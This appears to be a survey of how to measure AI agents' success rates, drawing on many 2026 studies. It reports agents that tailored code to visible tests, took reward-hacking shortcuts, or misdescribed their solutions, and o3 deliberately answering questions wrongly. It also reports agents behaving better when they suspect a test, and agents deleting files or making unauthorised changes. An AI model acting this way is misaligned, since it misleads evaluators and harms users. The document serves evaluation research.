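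An agent can fit the visible tests too closely even without cheating. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build other agents from written requirements. In the Creation part of the suite, each coding agent started from nothing and could repeatedly test its work on two visible cases. The evaluators then froze the finished agent and ran it on six hidden cases. Eleven of the 50 Creation runs finished with at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases, but those eleven averaged only 9.9 on the hidden ones.

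One of the eleven had written the two examples into its code. Tailoring explains only part of the gap, because the hidden cases also covered stated requirements that the examples left out. Many of the agents were also unreliable. Across all the Creation runs, 58.1% of the hidden-case executions that the evaluators traced failed a basic validity check, nearly always because the program crashed or timed out.

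In a cleaner comparison, also from *AgentSWE*, coding agents tried to improve a working agent, and the visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. The average gain was 13.1 points on visible cases and 1.8 on hidden ones. Some of that difference is chance, since the evaluators kept the version with the highest visible score, which favours lucky versions. But Wang and colleagues found solutions tailored to the visible cases in 14 of the 25 runs. Two coding agents, for example, used keywords to match each task to instructions prepared for the visible categories. They gained 8.1 and 59.4 points on visible cases and lost about 15 each on hidden ones.

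How often agents exploit a test depends heavily on what the test lets them exploit:

- The researcher peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured cheating rates of about 10% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. The environments contained deliberate temptations, so ordinary suites may produce lower rates.
- Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited 2,385 trajectories from 15 existing suites. They found evidence of available shortcuts and reward hacking in 67.0% of trajectories on Frontier Science and 66.7% of tasks in AutoLab.
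- Dong, Zhan and Hu ran four models on 13 Terminal-Bench tasks, for 156 trials in all, and report two passes by reward hacking.

Shao and colleagues also compared scores with and without the shortcut on tasks where they had both. The shortcut raised scores by 0.45 to 1.00, out of a maximum of 1. This shows how much a shortcut can add when an agent uses it, but not how inflated a typical suite's average is.

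### Suspecting a test

Models often recognise when they are being tested, and this sometimes affects what they do. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, which looked at the model's internal states as well as its words. In 43% of the audit's transcripts, a judge model linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. cheema points out that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the behaviour look better or worse, or by how much.

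The success rate on a task such as repairing a bug measures what an agent can do. Suspecting a test does not give an agent an ability it lacks, so signs of suspicion are no reason to cut its success rate by any particular amount. A safety score, by contrast, measures what an agent chooses to do when it could do otherwise. If the agent makes the safe choice only because it suspects a test, the score does not predict its behaviour in use.

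Suspicion can still affect a success rate in smaller ways. An agent may guess what hidden tests will check, as GPT-5.2 did in the Django task. It may also fail on purpose, in which case the success rate understates its ability. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because a high score would bring a penalty.

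Suspecting a test does not always raise a model's safety score. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. The gaps between tests and real use were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test, so those models may have been trying to satisfy a test they had misunderstood.

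This may also explain a result from peralice, who added one line to a task with a tempting shortcut. The line stated that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, which revealed that the task was a test and hinted at its purpose. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered a single environment, and peralice calls the findings tentative. An evaluator can make the same comparison on any suite by running some tasks both with and without such a line. If the success rate changes, the report should give both figures.

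### Checking whether the passes were earned

The first precaution is to use tasks that the model cannot have seen. OpenAI recommends tasks that experts write privately. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE does this for programming, with 113 original tasks based on 91 public projects. The task writers never submitted their solutions to those projects, so the solutions are not in the public code. *SWE-rebench* instead collects recent issues automatically, which takes less work and can continue indefinitely, but later models may have seen the older tasks. Its maintainers run the leaderboard, so nobody can submit a best-of-several score as pass@1.

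Some tests should stay hidden from the agent and from anyone tuning it. The *AgentSWE* procedure is a good way to do this. The agent practices on a few visible cases, then the result is frozen and run on the hidden cases, and both scores are reported. Hidden cases from the same pool as the visible ones show how far the agent has fitted its work to the examples, and hidden cases that cover the rest of the requirements show how complete the work is. Some examples should still be visible. On a task to build an agent that translates scientific PDFs, coding agents scored 0 with no examples and 34.3 with two, and four examples gave no further improvement.

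The third measure is to restrict the network and clear the environment. The agent's machine should not contain the reference solution, the hidden tests or any version history from after the starting point. If the task needs the internet, the evaluator can allow selected sites and record every visit. Safety is another reason for these limits. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how agents with internet access took action against real people during a cyber evaluation. The institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring trials as they ran.

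None of these measures will block every shortcut, so someone also has to read trajectories that passed. Evaluators tend to read the failures, because those need explaining, but a successful shortcut is recorded as a pass. Reading a random sample of passes lets evaluators estimate what share of all passes are suspect. If 5% were suspect, a random sample of 60 would have only about a one in twenty chance of containing none (0.95^60 = 0.046). Sixty clean trajectories are therefore fairly good evidence that fewer than 5% of passes are suspect, provided the readers can recognise a shortcut.

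Shao and colleagues call a score misleading only if the test made a shortcut available, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. An agent that opens a file of answers and then ignores it has not inflated its score. Kirgis and colleagues note that readers need the agent's complete instructions, as well as its actions, to judge whether something was a shortcut.

The agent's summary is not enough to establish how it passed. When a grader flagged some of Fable 5.2's trials, peralice first suspected a bug in the grader because the model's descriptions of its solutions looked honest, but the code contained different numbers from the descriptions. Unusually good results are worth checking in addition to the random sample. Both of the reward-hacking passes that Dong, Zhan and Hu found stood out once they printed the quantity the verdict was based on, such as the running time.

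The last step is to report the success rate with and without the suspect passes. Suppose an agent attempts 2,000 tasks once each and passes 1,200, a rate of 60%. Reviewers read 60 random passes and judge 6 of them suspect, or 10%. If the same share of all 1,200 passes is suspect, the rate without them is

0.60 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.54, or 54%

With only 60 trajectories, the Wilson interval for the suspect share is about 5% to 20%, so the pass rate without suspect passes could be between about 48% and 57%.

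This calculation counts suspect passes as failures, which may be too harsh, because an agent that took a shortcut might have solved the task without it. Rerunning those tasks with the shortcut removed would show whether it could. Dropping them from the total would assume that the agent would have done as well on them as on the rest. The choice can affect comparisons. When Dong, Zhan and Hu counted their two suspect passes as failures, the score of the model that produced them fell significantly below its leaderboard result on those tasks.

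### When the instructions did not forbid the shortcut

Evaluators disagree about whether a shortcut should count as a failure if no rule prohibited it. Noqta argues that an agent that reads a project's history is doing what any competent engineer would do, and that the fault lies with whoever left the solution there. Shao and colleagues argue, in effect, that whether the agent obeyed the rules doesn't matter, because ordinary searching or file reading can be permitted and still make the score worthless as a measure of ability.

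Their clearest example is an AutoLab task to discover a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. The best design, with 60 comparisons, was already public. The agent submitted it without any recorded search of its own and received full marks. The agent broke no rule and its answer was correct, but the pass is not evidence that it can discover a sorting network itself.

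Both positions can be right, because one concerns the agent's conduct and the other concerns what the score measures. An agent that copies a fix from the project's history has repaired the bug, and a user with the same history would be satisfied. The verdict is correct, so outcome validity holds, but task validity fails because the task did not test the ability to work out a repair. In the key-value store case, outcome validity fails because the verdict was wrong. No instruction required the store to keep data, but nobody who wanted a database could use it.

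A pass that relied on a shortcut should therefore count as a failure if the requester did not get what they needed or the agent broke a stated rule. If the result is good and the method was allowed, the pass can count toward a measure of usefulness, provided the same shortcut would exist in real use. It should not count as evidence of the ability the task was designed to test until the agent has passed again with the shortcut removed.

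If evaluators decide what counts as a legitimate pass after seeing the results, they can favour one agent, for example by treating a rival's passes with more suspicion. They should write down the permitted resources and the rule for suspect passes before the first trial, and have reviewers apply the rule without knowing which agent produced each trajectory. Explicitly banning shortcuts makes violations easier to classify, but some agents will obey the ban and others will not, so the success rate will depend partly on how well each agent follows instructions.

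## What an accurate pass rate still leaves out

Even if every verdict is correct and every pass was earned, two agents with the same success rate can differ in how predictable they are, how much damage they do, how good their successful work is and how much it costs.

### Consistency

Rabanser and colleagues use a measure called outcome consistency to show whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. If p is the share of a task's trials that pass, then

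outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if its trials all pass or all fail, and 0 if half of them pass. For agent A, which passed 60% of its trials in the earlier examples, the result is

(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.36 + 1 + 1) / 10 = 0.68

An agent that passed three of five trials on every task would have a success rate of 60% but an outcome consistency of only 0.04. A second agent that passed six of ten tasks every time and never passed the other four would have the same success rate but a consistency of 1. Users could learn which tasks not to give the second agent, but they would have to check every result from the first.

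An agent that always fails also scores 1 on outcome consistency, so the measure is only useful alongside the success rate. Pass^k avoids this problem by counting only repeated successes. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the team's results, lists an agent with 16.7% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than the 0.71 of another agent with 71.1% accuracy.

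The number of trials also affects the score. A task that the agent passes half the time should contribute 0, but five trials can't split evenly, and it would contribute 0.2 on average. With one trial per task, every agent would score 1. Comparing scores is therefore fair only when the agents had the same number of trials per task.

### Robustness and predictability

Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures that Rabanser and colleagues applied to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were 165 from GAIA, a suite that involves web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that had no known errors. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 if it had that setting.

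The researchers then repeated the tasks under altered conditions. They used GPT-4o to rephrase each task five times in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In other runs, a program made some tool calls fail or changed details such as field names and date formats. The robustness score is the success rate under the altered conditions divided by the normal rate, capped at 1. An agent whose success rate falls from 60% to 48% scores 0.80.

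To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent after a task how confident it was in its work. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the tasks given 80% confidence succeed. It discriminates well if successes tend to get higher confidence than failures. An agent that passes 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which results to check.

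Over the two years of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability (the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores) improved only a little, rising moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run of the same task, but in different orders. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA.

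Many models remained sensitive to rephrased instructions, but most handled failed tool calls well. The test of failed calls may have been too easy. The program introduced a fault into one call in five and, in the published pseudocode, then retried the call itself up to three times, with a chance of recovery of 30% on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. The agent would therefore receive an error on only about 2% of its calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

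Agents with almost the same accuracy can have different strengths. The Princeton tracker lists two agents with accuracies of 50.3% and 49.9%. The first is less consistent (0.55 versus 0.67) but handles rephrased instructions better (0.96 versus 0.87). A company might prefer the first if its customers type their own requests, or the second if it sends the same request every night.

The overall reliability score weights its three parts equally, which is a subjective choice. The least accurate agent on the tracker scores 0.69 for reliability, compared with 0.87 for the most reliable one, so an agent that usually fails can still get a score that sounds high. The study also used only one scaffold per suite, and setting the temperature to zero may have made some agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use.

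### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

An agent that fails the same tasks on every run is easier to debug and use safely than one that fails different tasks each time, so reliability is worth measuring separately from accuracy. One objection is that a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable, because an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent and can justifiably be certain of every result. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but reply that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks, and that developers keep making harder test suites.

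The objection becomes stronger for outcome consistency well before accuracy is perfect. If the average success rate is p, the lowest possible outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². This minimum is 0.04 at a success rate of 60% but 0.81 at 95%, so very accurate agents can't differ much on this measure. The success rate puts no similar limit on the damage an agent does when it fails, or on how far its performance drops when a user rewords a request.

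A second objection is that reliability isn't always desirable. People who use an agent for brainstorming want different ideas each time. Rabanser and colleagues agree and suggest that evaluators change the weights or leave out measures that conflict with the agent's purpose.

### The severity of failures

Rabanser and colleagues describe two hypothetical file-management agents that both succeed 80% of the time. When the first fails, it misnames a folder or puts a file in the wrong place, which takes a few seconds to correct. The second sometimes permanently deletes documents from a shared drive. Few companies would consider the two equally good, despite their identical success rates.

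To measure such differences, the researchers had a language model read the trajectories and look for broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount or opening an account without checking the customer's identity. A task with any violations gets a weight for the worst one: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The safety score is then

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average weight on those tasks)

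The safety score is kept out of overall reliability because a good average could hide rare but serious harm. But the safety score is also an average, so it has a similar weakness. An agent with low-severity violations on 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25, or 0.99, the same as an agent with high-severity violations on 1% of tasks. A separate count of severe violations would distinguish them.

The newest models broke fewer rules than older ones on τ-bench. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all models.

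User reports show how serious failures can be. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) found that nearly 60% of reported incidents with coding assistants caused high or critical damage. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 40% of the reports that indicated whether the data could be recovered described a partial or total loss. One agent removed an entire set of programming tools while trying to fix a missing header. People are probably more likely to report a disaster than a minor mistake, so these percentages don't show what share of all failures are severe.

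### Passing trials that broke a rule

An agent can also do harm and still pass, because checks of the final state can miss damage elsewhere and skipped steps.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a script that adds the contents of a source file to a destination file and renumbers the lines. Running the script again must not add the same content twice. The agent ensures this by emptying the source file after copying it. The task's original test reads only the destination file, so the trial passes. A separate harm test checks the source file and detects the loss.

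The researchers built the suite by having language models reword ordinary programming tasks until an agent both passed and caused a harm that a test could detect. They kept the 150 tasks that model judges rated highest, then tested four stronger agents on them. On average, these agents passed 95.1% of the tasks but passed 37.0% without causing the designated harm. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest pass rate, at 98.7%, and the lowest rate of passing without causing the harm, at 26.7%.

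These results do not show how often agents cause harm in ordinary work, because the researchers selected tasks in which an agent had already caused harm. Human reviewers also judged four of 25 sampled tasks invalid. However, each harm test checks for only one kind of damage, so the tests could miss other kinds.

The simplest way to score completion and rule-keeping together is to count a success only if the agent broke no rules. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, call this completion under policy:

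completion under policy = (number of tasks completed with no violations) / (number of tasks)

Three agents tested on business websites completed 24.3% of tasks on average, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule. The agents therefore broke at least one rule in about 38% of the tasks they completed.

A compliance rate alone would reward inactivity, since an agent that does nothing breaks few rules. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer-management software, the model with the best record of avoiding forbidden actions ranked 14th out of 16 overall. Completion under policy penalises both breaking rules and doing nothing, but it doesn't show which one caused a low score. Evaluators should publish the ordinary success rate alongside completion under policy.

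In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) applied a joint score to τ-bench that counted a pass only if the agent also met six conditions. They tested three models with four trials per task and had GPT-5 judge whether the agent in each conversation obeyed the rules, described them correctly, reported data accurately, did what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions.

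| Model | Retail: all passes | Retail: no violations | Airline: all passes | Airline: no violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |

Depending on the model, between 27% and 78% of passes involved a violation. Mistral had a higher success rate than Kimi on the retail tasks, but Kimi had the higher rate when only passes without violations counted. Many of Mistral's violations were false statements, such as invented flight details or wrong refund calculations, so the database could be correct even though the customer had been misinformed.

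The judge flagged 131 airline passes, and a manual review of all of them confirmed about 94% to 95%. Few of the flags were therefore false, but the review did not measure how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 also judged its own conversations, which may have raised its score. The all-or-nothing rule counts an inaccurate sentence the same as a forbidden refund, so the drop in the success rate does not measure how much harm the violations would cause.

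An alternative is to list the changes each task permits and compare them with the changes the agent made. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For example, an agent asked to move one meeting is not permitted to cancel the whole series. In 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal, the agent also made an unauthorised change.

Much of that figure comes from deliberately ambiguous requests, such as asking the agent to forward an email when two emails fit the description. The agent should ask which one the user means, and any change it makes before asking is a violation. These tasks have no goal to check, so every run automatically counts as successful. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs made an unauthorised change.

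Models still differed widely in how often they made unauthorised changes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 88.1% and 87.6% of runs, but made unauthorised changes in 7.5% and 23.9%. In a smaller experiment, a policy of asking for confirmation reduced such changes by 52% to 71% for three models and lowered their goal rates by 13 to 17 percentage points. An evaluator who measured only the goal rate would have concluded that the policy made the agents worse.

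### Quality above the pass mark

Many tasks have a definite correct result, but others can be done better or worse. One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 is to speed up a slow database query. The test times the new query, passes it if the time is below a threshold, and discards the measurement. Dong, Zhan and Hu found that the tests for 18 of the suite's 89 tasks compare a quantity with a threshold in this way.

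In their 156-trial rerun, each model attempted 13 of these tasks three times each, and the tests printed the quantity. The pass rates of Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro were too similar to separate statistically. But on a portfolio-optimization task that all three models passed every time, Claude Opus 5's solutions had a median speedup of 10.9 times. Those of the other two had a median of 1.3 times, about the same as the reference solution.

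The evidence for an overall ranking is weaker. When the researchers combined the quantities from all 13 tasks, they could tell apart the models in only one of the three tied pairs, and that difference disappeared when they looked only at passing trials. With three trials per task, the rerun is better for finding large differences in quality on particular tasks than for determining which model is best overall.

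For tasks of this kind, Dong, Zhan and Hu propose a graded score. Let J be a positive quantity such as a speedup. The score for a passing trial is

score = log(J / baseline) / log(reference / baseline)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. A failed trial scores 0. The baseline might be the original program's speed, while the reference is an expert's result, so matching the expert scores 1.

Suppose the expert made a program 4 times faster. An agent that makes it 2 times faster scores 0.5, one that makes it 8 times faster scores 1.5, and one that makes it 64 times faster reaches the maximum of 3. The score is logarithmic, so each doubling in speed earns equal credit. The maximum stops a task with a weak expert reference from dominating the average. In SWE-fficiency, a suite of tasks that involve speeding up programs, one expert improved a program by only 0.1%, and without the maximum that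 task would have accounted for a third of the total score.

The graded score was most useful when agents often beat the reference. ALE-Bench has 40 programming contests, and nearly half of the recorded runs beat the median human contestant. The top ten models formed a single statistical tier when that contestant's result was the pass mark, but the graded score separated them into three tiers.

Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's result did not work as well. Later models formed two tiers, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every contest. A single pass mark only separates models whose ability is close to it.

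Graded scoring did not help everywhere. On MLE-bench, a suite of machine-learning competitions, pass/fail scoring produced four tiers and the graded score produced three, because a few extreme results made the averages noisier. On SWE-fficiency, both produced four tiers, while a score that gave partial credit up to the reference but no extra credit for beating it produced five. In a collection of METR tasks, only 3.7% of runs beat the reference, so a graded score could add little information. Graded scoring also doesn't apply to a task with a single correct outcome, such as changing a customer's address.

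### Cost per success

Agents with similar pass rates can also cost very different amounts to run. Dong, Zhan and Hu examined leaderboard records for all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. Among four top-ten agents with statistically tied pass rates, the median cost of a trial ranged from $0.44 to $2.47, a 5.5-fold difference when calculated from unrounded costs. The agent with the lowest median cost used the model with the highest price per token, so token prices alone are a poor guide to an agent's cost.

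The cost per success includes the money spent on failed trials:

cost per success = total cost of all trials / number of passes

When every task has the same number of trials, the cost per success equals the average cost of a trial divided by the success rate. An agent that costs $1.00 per trial and passes 50% of the time costs $2.00 per success. An agent that costs $1.50 per trial and passes 90% of the time costs $1.67 per success, so it is cheaper overall even though each trial is more expensive. The calculation needs the average trial cost rather than the median, which can be far lower when a few trials run very long.

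It also leaves out the cost of checking the work. If a person spends $10 of working time checking each result, the cost per success becomes $11.00/0.5 = $22.00 for the less reliable agent and $11.50/0.9 = $12.78 for the more reliable one, which now has a much larger advantage. Repairing damage from failed trials would add to these costs.

An agent can have a low cost per success and still fail some tasks every time. If each of agent A's 50 trials cost $1, its 30 passes would cost an average of $1.67 each, even though it never passed tasks 9 and 10. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026) reports the cost per valid success, where a success is valid if no forbidden change took effect. This prevents an agent from looking cheap because it skips required safeguards.

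Dong, Zhan and Hu recommend reporting cost separately from quality, because any combined score depends on an assumption about how much quality is worth giving up for a lower price. When they tried such a score on ALE-Bench and varied that assumption from half to double, 129 of 137 neighbouring pairs of models changed order.

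## Estimating success in open-ended work

Every calculation so far has used a suite of tasks written in advance. An agent that keeps a company's accounts or helps with a year-long research project has no such suite, so anyone measuring its success rate must make several decisions that a suite would have settled.

Computing a pass rate requires a list of tasks to count. If a manager asks an agent to sort out the late payments, that could count as one task or forty. Each task also needs a clear end. Keeping a website running has none, so the number of failures per week would describe that work better. The grader has to be able to recognize a correct result, which can take minutes for a bug fix with tests but may take years for a choice of research direction. Trials should be independent, but an agent in use works with its own earlier notes and files, so a wrong entry in March can spoil the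 accounts for April. The environment should also stay the same across trials, but real customers, prices and software change.

### What counts as one task

The same work can have different success rates depending on what counts as a task. Suppose an agent enters 20 invoices a month and gets 95% of them right. Its success rate is 95% if each invoice is a task. If the task is the whole month's accounts, and one wrong invoice makes them fail, the rate is 0.95^20, or about 36%, assuming errors are independent.

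The difference can be even larger in practice. Shi and colleagues divided each of their 106 business-software tasks into weighted checkpoints. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 3.8% of the tasks but earned 43.9% of the checkpoint credit. GPT-5.5 ranked above GPT-5.4 on checkpoint credit (43.8% to 37.0%) but below it on whole tasks completed (two to four), although a difference of two tasks could easily be due to chance.

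METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts work as one task only if it is coherent and hard to split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems are therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times, and the invoices are 20 tasks. Debugging a complex system is a single task, because each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

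That convention suits a measure of ability. A company deciding whether to hand its accounts to an agent may care more about the whole month, since it has to file the accounts together. A practical unit is the smallest piece of work that the requester would accept or reject on its own. The evaluator should fix the unit before seeing any results and publish it with the rate.

### Correcting for the mix of tasks

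Suppose an agent passes 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. On a suite with equal numbers of each, it scores 60%. If four in five of a company's tasks are hard, the expected rate there is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%

In reweighting, the evaluator multiplies the pass rate for each category by that category's share of the real work and adds up the results. The evaluator can estimate these shares by sorting a random sample of real requests into the suite's categories.

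Success rates can differ a great deal between categories of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents used by OpenAI's researchers succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of trained models. A team that delegated nine such checks for every coding task would see an overall success rate of about 74%, while a team that delegated nine coding tasks for every check would see about 30%.

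Reweighting usually reduces precision somewhat. If the agent in the first example attempted 50 easy and 50 hard tasks once each, the standard error is 3.9 percentage points for the 60% and 5.3 for the 42%. The error is larger for the 42% because that estimate depends mostly on the hard tasks, which are only half of the sample.

Reweighting cannot estimate a pass rate for work that the suite does not contain. Suppose a quarter of the company's tasks have no counterpart in the suite, and the rest have the mix above. The agent would succeed at 42% of those three quarters, or 31.5% of all tasks. It could succeed at anywhere from none to all of the remaining quarter, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 31.5% to 56.5%. Reweighting also assumes that hard tasks in the suite are as hard for the agent as hard tasks at the company. Narrower categories make this assumption more plausible but leave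 fewer tasks in each category.

### How success changes with length

Most suites consist of fairly short tasks, and agents tend to do worse on long ones. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) measured this with 396 tasks, divided equally among four durations and three fields. Ten open models attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, which produced 23,392 completed trials. The table shows averages over the ten models with the simpler scaffold. The last three columns give partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1.

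| Estimated human time | Pass rate | Programming | Web research | Document processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Over 2 hours | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The pass rate fell by 24 points between the shortest and longest tasks, but tasks of over two hours were no harder on average than slightly shorter ones. The field mattered as much as the length. As tasks got longer, partial credit halved in programming but barely changed in document processing, probably because the time a person needs poorly predicts how much an agent has to do. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes might need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for programming tasks of the same length.

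Pass rates also fell more for some models than for others as tasks got longer. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest pass rate on the shortest tasks (94.9%) but fell to 66.7% on the longest, well behind three models that it had narrowly beaten. DeepSeek V3 fell from 92.9% to 79.8%, and Mistral Nemo from 53.5% to 8.1%. The agent that does best on short tasks may therefore not be the best choice for long ones.

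Some of the decline may come from the test conditions. Khanal and colleagues stopped any trial that used 120,000 tokens of input, a limit that long tasks are more likely to reach. In a pilot run, three models on free services finished the short tasks but used up their daily allowance before the long ones, and the missing trials raised their apparent pass rates by up to 15%.

### Multiplying the success rate of each step

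Multiplying the success rates of individual steps gives the success rate on a long task only if errors are independent and the agent never repairs one. Under those assumptions, an agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time would complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99^100).

Agents can correct some of their errors. If an agent with a 1% error rate per step corrects half of its mistakes, its effective error rate is 0.5% per step, and it would complete 0.995^100, or 61%, of 100-step tasks. If it corrected nine in ten, it would complete about 90%.

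Errors also tend to cluster in particular tasks. Suppose an agent attempts a set of 100-step tasks, making no errors on half of them and having a 2% chance of error per step on the other half. Its average success rate is still 99% per step, but it completes all of the first half and 13% of the second, or 57% overall. Multiplying the average across steps is the same mistake as calculating pass^k from a suite-wide pass rate.

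The prediction can also be too high if errors become more likely as a run goes on. With a 1% risk per step for the first 50 steps and 3% for the next 50, 13% of 100-step tasks would succeed. *How Fast Do Agents Rot* (2026) reports that the risk does rise during long runs. It recommends measuring reliability per step on one's own tasks and planning for a lower success rate than a constant risk would imply.

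Khanal and colleagues also conclude that success falls faster than a constant error rate predicts, but their results only partly support this. They treat the tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours as four times as long as the shortest ones. Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of the shortest tasks, so a constant error rate predicts that it would pass 0.758^4, or 33%, of the longer ones. It passed only 22.2%. But eight of the ten models did better on the longer tasks than the same calculation predicts. DeepSeek V3, for example, passed 84.8%, while the prediction was 74%.

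### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. A reader who doesn't know the task suite can learn little from a 50% pass rate, but can get at least a rough idea of the work from a two-hour horizon.

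To estimate it, METR pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The agent then makes six attempts at each task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking. A statistical model relates success to human time. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, it is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

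Here p is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The agent's results determine α and β, and β sets how much the chance of success falls each time the task length doubles. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

For example, suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6. The model predicts that the agent will pass 77% of 30-minute tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is only 24 minutes.

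The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish these tasks several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so it isn't 50% on every task at the horizon. For example, METR had estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

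Horizons have grown quickly. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about five for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. In November, METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), added much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

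### How far to trust a horizon

The exact figures are much less certain than the growth. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite had few tasks that the model could not do. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes that suite of 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Until the November update, METR warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

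The choice of tasks also affects the measured horizon. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes, while the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Choices in the analysis have a smaller effect. METR (2026) reports that correcting a modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

METR's method leaves out people's failed attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they are if the people who gave up would have needed longer than those who succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that including failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models alike leaves the growth rate unchanged.

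METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

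A horizon also applies only to work like that in the suite, mainly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. A January note by one of the method's creators (METR, 2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. The tasks are self-contained, so agents should be compared with a new employee or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. Few people would delegate work with a 50% chance of success, but the suite cannot measure a 99% horizon. According to the note, that would take about 300 very diverse tasks in each range of lengths. Far fewer than 1% of them could be faulty, because if 2% were impossible, even a perfect agent would never reach 99%.

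### Grading a sample of real work

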